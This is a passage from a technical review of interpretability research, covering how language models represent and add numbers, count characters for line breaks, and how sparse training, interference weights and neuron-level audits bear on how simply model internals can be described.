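| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix summarizes the representation well for addition and subtraction, but it does worse than the nine main directions on the other three tasks. So a short description of a representation can be accurate for one use and still leave out information needed for another.

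Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock face. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted periodic formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

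They couldn't find the rotation itself. Adding two angles requires products, as in

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

and they could not isolate where the model computes them. The evidence shows what goes into the MLP blocks and what comes out, but not how one becomes the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that the "Clock" method could be one of several that a model uses together, and found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

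### Small networks that learned one task in different ways

The name "Clock" comes from earlier work on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around the way hours do, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer trained on this task places numbers on circles and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar one-layer networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used another method.

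Both methods begin by placing each number at an angle wa on a circle, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The Clock method adds the two angles. The "Pizza" method averages the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The direction of this average depends on the sum, and its length depends on the difference between the numbers. An MLP block then doubles the angle. The two methods therefore give different scores to a candidate answer c:

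| Method | Score for c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |

The extra factor makes the Pizza method unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. In a network whose attention weights were fixed to be equal, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. That network got only 32.8% of the problems right using one circle but 91.4% using three, because the errors from each circle fell on different problems.

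A network with ordinary attention learned the Clock method from the same data. Changing the attention strength or network width could change which method a network learned, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel. Even a very simple task doesn't determine which mechanism a network will learn, and unreliable methods can be accurate when combined.

Whether the Clock and Pizza methods count as different depends on how much detail the description includes. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the Clock method adds angles, which requires multiplication, while the Pizza method initially only adds vectors. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both carry out one more general procedure, related to the Chinese remainder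 theorem. The theorem shows that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

In the networks that McCracken and colleagues studied, each circle narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and the correct answer is the candidate they share. They proved that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this pattern in networks of both kinds. A single description of both kinds is shorter, but it omits the difference that predicts which problems a Pizza network is likely to get wrong.

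A short account can also leave a difficult step unexplained. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP block doubles the angle, but only by checking the block's output for every input. The 2024 paper explains that the block does this through a form of numerical integration.

### Whether the accounts of addition describe one mechanism

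*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on addition in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but the two accounts overlap more than those labels suggest. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni et al. both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and located most of the computation in middle and late MLP blocks at the last position. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as following a heuristic rule or as having a pattern with period 10. Similarly, the path in Haiku that computes the last digit resembles the short-period patterns, and the path that roughly estimates the sum resembles the long-period ones.

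Ameisen and colleagues make the same comparison but also find features that don't fit it. Some respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which the periods on the helix don't describe well. This is consistent with the model losing a quarter of its performance when periodic formulas replace the inputs to its neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also consider periodic features only part of the mechanism.

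Some disagreements are about what the models compute, not only how to describe it. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that MLP blocks mainly estimated the size of the answer, while attention handled properties such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP blocks did most of the computation for every period in the number representations. The two studies may have found different mechanisms, because Zhou and colleagues mainly examined a GPT-2 model trained further on addition. Similar representations don't show that models use the same mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic patterns in the number representations of all the models it studied, but only some models arrange them so that a simple linear classifier can use them.

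In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that the rules and the rotations can be one mechanism. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could move six places around it instead.

To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's activity from the month question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then answered 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases. Copying activity from "6+8=" into a month question produced "February". When the model got a month question wrong, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month. For twenty months after October, for example, it computed 30 but gave the wrong month.

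Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced accuracy only to 86%. The same 28 neurons also help with problems about weekdays and hours.

Each of the 28 neurons looks like one of Nikankin's rules. For example, one activates when an odd and an even number are added, and another when both are even. But the neurons also fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group adds a vector to the circle with that period, and together the vectors point to the position of the sum. Rotation describes this combined effect, which a list of rules for individual neurons leaves out. For 36 + 59, the vectors would point to 1 on the circle of period 2, 0 on the circle of period 5, and 5 on the circle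 of period 10. The longer periods distinguish 95 from 85 and 75.

On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take in one number through one half of their input and the other number through the other half, then multiply the two. This may be the kind of multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for but could not isolate in GPT-J, whose neurons don't multiply their inputs in this way.

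The account is still incomplete. The 86% figure applies to one layer, with the rest of the model running normally, and most of the lost accuracy was on problems with two large numbers. The researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold to change the answer by moving the sum around them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which presents the same work, acknowledges that this leaves a gap in the explanation. The researchers tested only one model and didn't study how it converts 14 to February.

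So the three accounts of addition partly describe the same structure, but none explains all of a model's behaviour. A model may also use exact and approximate methods together, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out.

### Counting characters along a curve

Changing the description made a clearer difference in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 (archival version, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). It examined how Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, not characters, so it must work out how many characters the line already contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word fits. In one example, the limit is about 50 characters and the line already has 42. "Aluminum", with its space and full stop, would add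 ten more, so the model starts a new line.

The attribution graph showed features for the current position and for the width of the previous line. These combined into features for the space remaining, which then combined with features for the next word. Ten features represented the position, each active over one of a set of overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a single twisting curve (a kind of manifold), and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features mark points along this curve, and the model represents counts between them by activating two or three neighbouring features at different strengths. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by moving its activations to another point on the curve. Removing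 the six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very large activations, and separate dimensions would use up too much of the residual stream. A curve also lets the model compare two numbers by rotating one representation relative to the other, as some attention heads do with the current position and the line width. Before the rotation, the two representations have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly greater than the position, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches.

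A feature-by-feature account of the same comparison needs a separate weight for every pair. With ten features for the width and ten for the position, each head would have 100 pairs, while the geometric account needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax". The graph of features can be correct, but it is needlessly complicated if the features are points on a curve.

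The later decision about whether to break the line is also easier to describe geometrically. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

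The researchers needed the features to find the curve. They first tried to study the model without them, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The geometric description is also easiest to find for a known, continuous quantity such as a count. The researchers relied entirely on features for the steps that predict the next word from its meaning, and they have no general method for finding simpler structures automatically.

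Even the counting is complicated, because no single attention head can produce the whole curve and several heads must each contribute a piece. In the first layer, five important heads make rough estimates based on the number of tokens since the last line break and an average length of about four characters. They then adjust for tokens longer or shorter than average. Together their estimates explain 93% of the variation in the count, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 97%. Three heads also together measure the space remaining, because the output of one of them alone is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining.

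Some strings can distort these rough estimates. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, those heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, but several others from code also disrupted the prediction. The curve briefly describes how the model represents a count, but predicting this error requires knowing what the individual heads respond to.

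## Networks trained to have simpler internals

The accounts of addition and line-breaking describe models trained in the ordinary way, which rewards accurate predictions and does nothing to keep the graph small. These accounts therefore can't show whether the tasks needed so many parts. To find out, some researchers train networks to use few connections and then measure how much performance the networks lose.

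### Holding nearly all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries (channels) of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many channels.

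Training starts with a dense network, in which any weight can be nonzero. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps a smaller and smaller share until it reaches the target, usually halfway through training. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if it grows large enough.

The researchers also gave the models a dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens often follow each other. (In a model of English, such a table could favour "are" after "parents" without any circuit.)

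To measure the circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each offer two possible continuations. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one residual channel. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer on a typical prompt. They fixed all other nodes at their average activation over the training data.

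Circuits in the sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and predictions better.

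### A circuit with nine edges

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

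The circuit has nine edges, few enough for a person to read. It resembles the one for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, where an attention head also carries a two-way signal to where the model uses it. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce most of the agreement behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the tasks, models and definitions of an edge all differ.

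A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this description is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model does make this mistake on long lists, and that dense models of similar ability do too.

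The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even the bracket circuit is not fully explained. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the short description leaves out have another 1,217.

### Linking sparse models to dense ones

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this as an open problem.

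These experiments show that a very small solution exists for closing a string, though training a network to find it has serious drawbacks. They don't show that a dense model uses the same solution, since two networks can learn different methods from the same data, as the Clock and Pizza networks did. Both kinds of model fail on long lists, which hints at a shared method, but dense models could fail there for another reason.

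For more direct evidence, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing four-layer dense model. Before every block, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. They also ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and trained the sparse model and bridges so that the hybrids' predictions would match the dense model's.

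The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model. When they edited the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second task, an edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon where a line should end, but the effect was weaker. So the dense model has a direction for quotation mark type, and that direction affects its output. The test doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses the direction through the same few edges as the sparse model.

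### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Even in a sparse model, a small circuit may not be what the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on a collection of simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

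Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model had learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. A small circuit with good scores is therefore weak evidence of how the model works, since the search can assemble one for a rule the model never learned.

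The circuits for real tasks had related faults. In one, an attention head that normally attends to the person's name attended equally to every word instead. Some nodes changed meaning after the search removed the others. This is partly because the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair magnifies whatever the search leaves in place. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

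Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second name and predicting the opposite pronoun. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, but many of the circuits were wrong on nearly all of them.

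Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The criticism applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values. Drori writes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on decomposing model weights suspected a similar problem in recent research on neurons, but hadn't checked.

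Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to cover no more than half of the text and keep working on ten new samples.

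By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The fairest comparison is between two of Drori's models that share an architecture and training text, where the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

This supports the view that sparse training simplifies the model itself, not only the circuits that a search extracts from it. But part of the gap arises because a single weight in a dense model rarely has an effect large enough to measure. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule.

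### Closing most of the paths through attention

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts from a finished model and tries to keep its accuracy while closing as many attention connections as possible. It gives each head an on–off gate for every pair of token positions. For a position i that is looking and a position j that it might look at, the gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q and k are the head's query and key vectors and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate lets nothing through. Training then solves

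minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is a limit that the researchers choose. In practice, they minimise the number of open gates plus λ × (loss − τ) and keep adjusting λ. When the loss is below the limit, λ falls and the pressure to close gates dominates. When the loss is above it, λ rises and accuracy takes priority. Training thus goes on closing gates until accuracy starts to suffer.

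| Model | Original loss | Limit on loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. An increase of 0.04 means the probability of the correct token falls by about 4% on a typical prediction, for example from 50% to 48%. In the retrained GPT-2, a typical head reads nothing at most positions.

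Retraining also shrank the circuits. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads to keep 90% of the preference for the right answer, while the retrained one needed 9. On other tasks, including the indirect-object task, retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

Attribution graphs also became easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" have a direct edge to the answer "small". In the original GPT-2, more than 40 heads carry 80% of that effect. In the retrained model, five heads do, and all of them move information directly from "large" to the final position. Closed gates have no effect, so finding the heads that produce a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours.

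So most attention paths aren't needed for accurate prediction. This is stronger evidence of redundancy than weight-sparse training gives, because accuracy falls so little and one of the models has 7 billion parameters. But retraining changes the model's weights rather than just removing unused parts, so the five remaining heads may do work that the original divided differently. The method also leaves the MLP blocks dense, so it would do little to simplify the choice of verb after "The parents".

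Deleting weights from a trained model doesn't necessarily simplify its computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits for recognising a type of image took up 19.8% of the nodes in a vision transformer. After the researchers removed 70% of the model's weights, their share rose by about one percentage point.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also produce the same outputs with very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

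One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the program varied the networks that drew them, sometimes adding neurons. Over many generations, visitors bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The new picture looks identical to the original.

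In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the left and right halves match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can narrow the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

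The researchers call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, as several separate pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one when described in other units, as Haiku's character count turned out to be. To check this, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in each layer instead of single neurons, and changed the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. The choice of units therefore probably doesn't explain the disorder, though a description they didn't test could still reveal order.

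The inference from networks that draw a skull to language models is much weaker. A network that draws one picture is trained on every possible input, so it gains nothing from learning a rule that would also work on other inputs. A language model gets millions of examples of the same regularities and has to handle text that wasn't in its training data. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training a network on many skulls might bring the fractured pieces together.

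Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate mechanisms for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. The researchers reply that wider training could have hidden the fracture without repairing it, as in the skull. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

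Studies of model internals give mixed evidence of fracture. The parallel paths that Haiku uses for addition compute different things, the last digit and the rough size, so they aren't copies of one mechanism, although Kumar and colleagues cite them as a sign of fracture. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses the same neurons for ordinary sums and calendar questions, which is close to the opposite of fracture. But Llama also has a separate group of neurons for choosing a verb after "there", which could be a case of one grammatical rule split by context.

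Gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder either. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to match a fixed target picture without people choosing pictures along the way.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, showed that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks if the training objective rewards order. They added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and trained the first to make its activations easy to compress. A network trained this way produced nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary one, but its neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

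Adding the second network also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Such a transformer typically memorises its training problems long before it can solve new ones. With the second network, it reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. For this task, orderly internals may therefore have a practical benefit as well as being easier to read. Sheppard and colleagues haven't shown the same for large language models.

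### Connections that exist only by accident

Some connections in a trained model may have no function. Suppose one feature writes a vector d to the residual stream and a later feature responds to a direction e. The strength of the direct connection between them is e · d, which researchers call a virtual weight. The model doesn't store this number, which follows from what the two features write and read.

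If features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so even unrelated features have nonzero virtual weights between them. For example, three features in a two-dimensional stream might have vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. A later part that reads the first feature's direction then has the intended virtual weight of 1 from that feature, but also an interference weight of −0.5 from each of the other two.

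Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained two small networks on the same artificial task from different random starting points. The networks ended up with similar useful weights but different interference weights. In a more realistic version, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so size alone couldn't separate them. The researchers say they developed attribution graphs, which include only the features active on one prompt, mainly to avoid this problem.

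Weight-sparse training is another way to avoid interference. Leo Gao explains in an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that it guarantees sparse interactions without interference, but at a "terrible cost" in training.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP block with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

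They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a likely next token. With the same w and s, a weight to a token with a probability of 0.5 is about 2,500 times as effective as a weight to a token with a probability of 0.0001. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a negative value means the model predicts better without it.

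In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes it worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T".

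In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% were dead, and about 40% were harmful on average, though many of these had effects too close to zero for the sign to be certain. Together, the harmful weights raised the loss by only about 8% as much as the helpful ones lowered it, and the most effective weights were almost all helpful.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole set, starting with the least effective:

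| Virtual weights kept | Number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model's original loss was about 3.4, so most of the virtual weights are nearly irrelevant. But no clear gap separates the weights that matter from the rest, as was also true of the neurons that predict common words. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the model has parameters, its predictions became much worse. They estimate that the most helpful 2.4% provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

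A description longer than the thing it describes is a sign of poorly chosen units. Turner and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might replace many separate weights with a few general ones. But better units wouldn't remove the interference from the model itself, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that many other connections share. Deleting the link from "IN" to "utions" would disturb those other connections.

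## Surveys of individual neurons in current models

Turner and colleagues described their small model using features from an added network, and the description was longer than the model. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the model's own MLP neurons are good units of description after all. If a person can explain most neurons in one sentence each, the computation might be less complex than it looks.

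By 2023, most of the field had given up on interpreting individual neurons. That year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons in a one-layer language model out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. An OpenAI project that explained neurons automatically found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition seemed to explain these results. If a network uses the same neuron for unrelated things simply because they rarely interfere, a researcher who knows one of the neuron's functions can infer almost nothing about the others.

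In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata cites both results and argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion. He presents the essay as a "working hypothesis". Cammarata helped start the OpenAI project and worked on *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons well known. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in models being readable.

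### Rereading an early image network

The best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers used as their main test case. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report on the essay. If so, other objects with the same V shape should also activate the neuron, which we wouldn't expect if unrelated features were packed into it arbitrarily.

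Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature appears to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought that the network stored the car signal in these neurons so that a later layer could recover it. That would require a later neuron to read the car signal from the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata reports that none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This weakens the evidence for superposition from InceptionV1, but not the evidence from toy networks, in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it directly.

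In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the model's size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons in the retrained network to be easily interpretable. So at least in this network, much of the apparent complexity came from the architecture rather than the task.

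Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most mixed neurons. This tests superposition more directly than rereading old examples, though it relies on his judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

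*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another early image classifier. It compares single neurons with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of the network's function and were harder to understand. AlexNet's old architecture might explain this result too, but the result is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's stronger claim that even the original InceptionV1 wasn't really tangled.

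### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

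Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find two triggers that seem unrelated. Cammarata says he followed neurons through training and saw such links form. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, and found that they were starting to respond to neighbouring features.

If a chain of small steps links a neuron's jobs, someone who knows one job should be able to guess another better than chance, which shouldn't be possible if the network packed them together arbitrarily, as in superposition. But people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact. Watching the steps happen in order reduces the risk of imagining a chain, and predicting a neuron's next job before it appears would reduce it further.

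Even if the idea is right, it doesn't necessarily make the description of a neuron much shorter. The history explains why the letters and the phrase belong together, but a reader still needs to know about both to predict when the "iy" neuron will be active.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of what he calls "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

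A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In Qwen and Llama models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the neuron's input, g and u are learned directions, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU acts as a gate. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3, the gate's value is about 2.9. If u · x is then 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector to the residual stream. If u · x is −2, the neuron subtracts the same amount. The neuron in Gemma 2B that favours plural verbs when positive and singular verbs when negative is an example of a neuron whose two poles have related jobs.

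Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons does. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Some of those neurons still have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

The figures also depend on the minimum activation counted. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Lowering the threshold changes its description from a Titanic neuron to one that covers a loose group of related subjects. He says that including weak activations mostly adds related subjects rather than making a neuron impossible to interpret.

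Researchers can set the threshold as a share of the neuron's strongest activation or as a percentile, and the two can give very different results for a neuron that is rarely active. If a neuron responds strongly to one token in 10,000, the top 1% of its activations contains 99 weak ones for every strong one. A researcher who samples evenly from that 1% will see very few of the tokens that the neuron responds to strongly.

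Mistakes in the tools can also make neurons look less readable than they are. An automated tool assigned the Titanic neuron several "unrelated jobs", but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. When Cammarata examined small sets of neurons more closely and considered only strong activations, he found that about 97% weren't arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall score mainly because early readers wanted one, and warns against treating it as precise.

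The models, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have changed.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports more systematic tests. All five researchers, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so the study isn't an independent check of the essay. It tests whether descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do, which is a higher standard than whether the descriptions sound plausible.

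Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase would make the correct token about 6% less likely on a typical prediction. Weak activations, which are often the hardest to describe, therefore matter fairly little in these experts.

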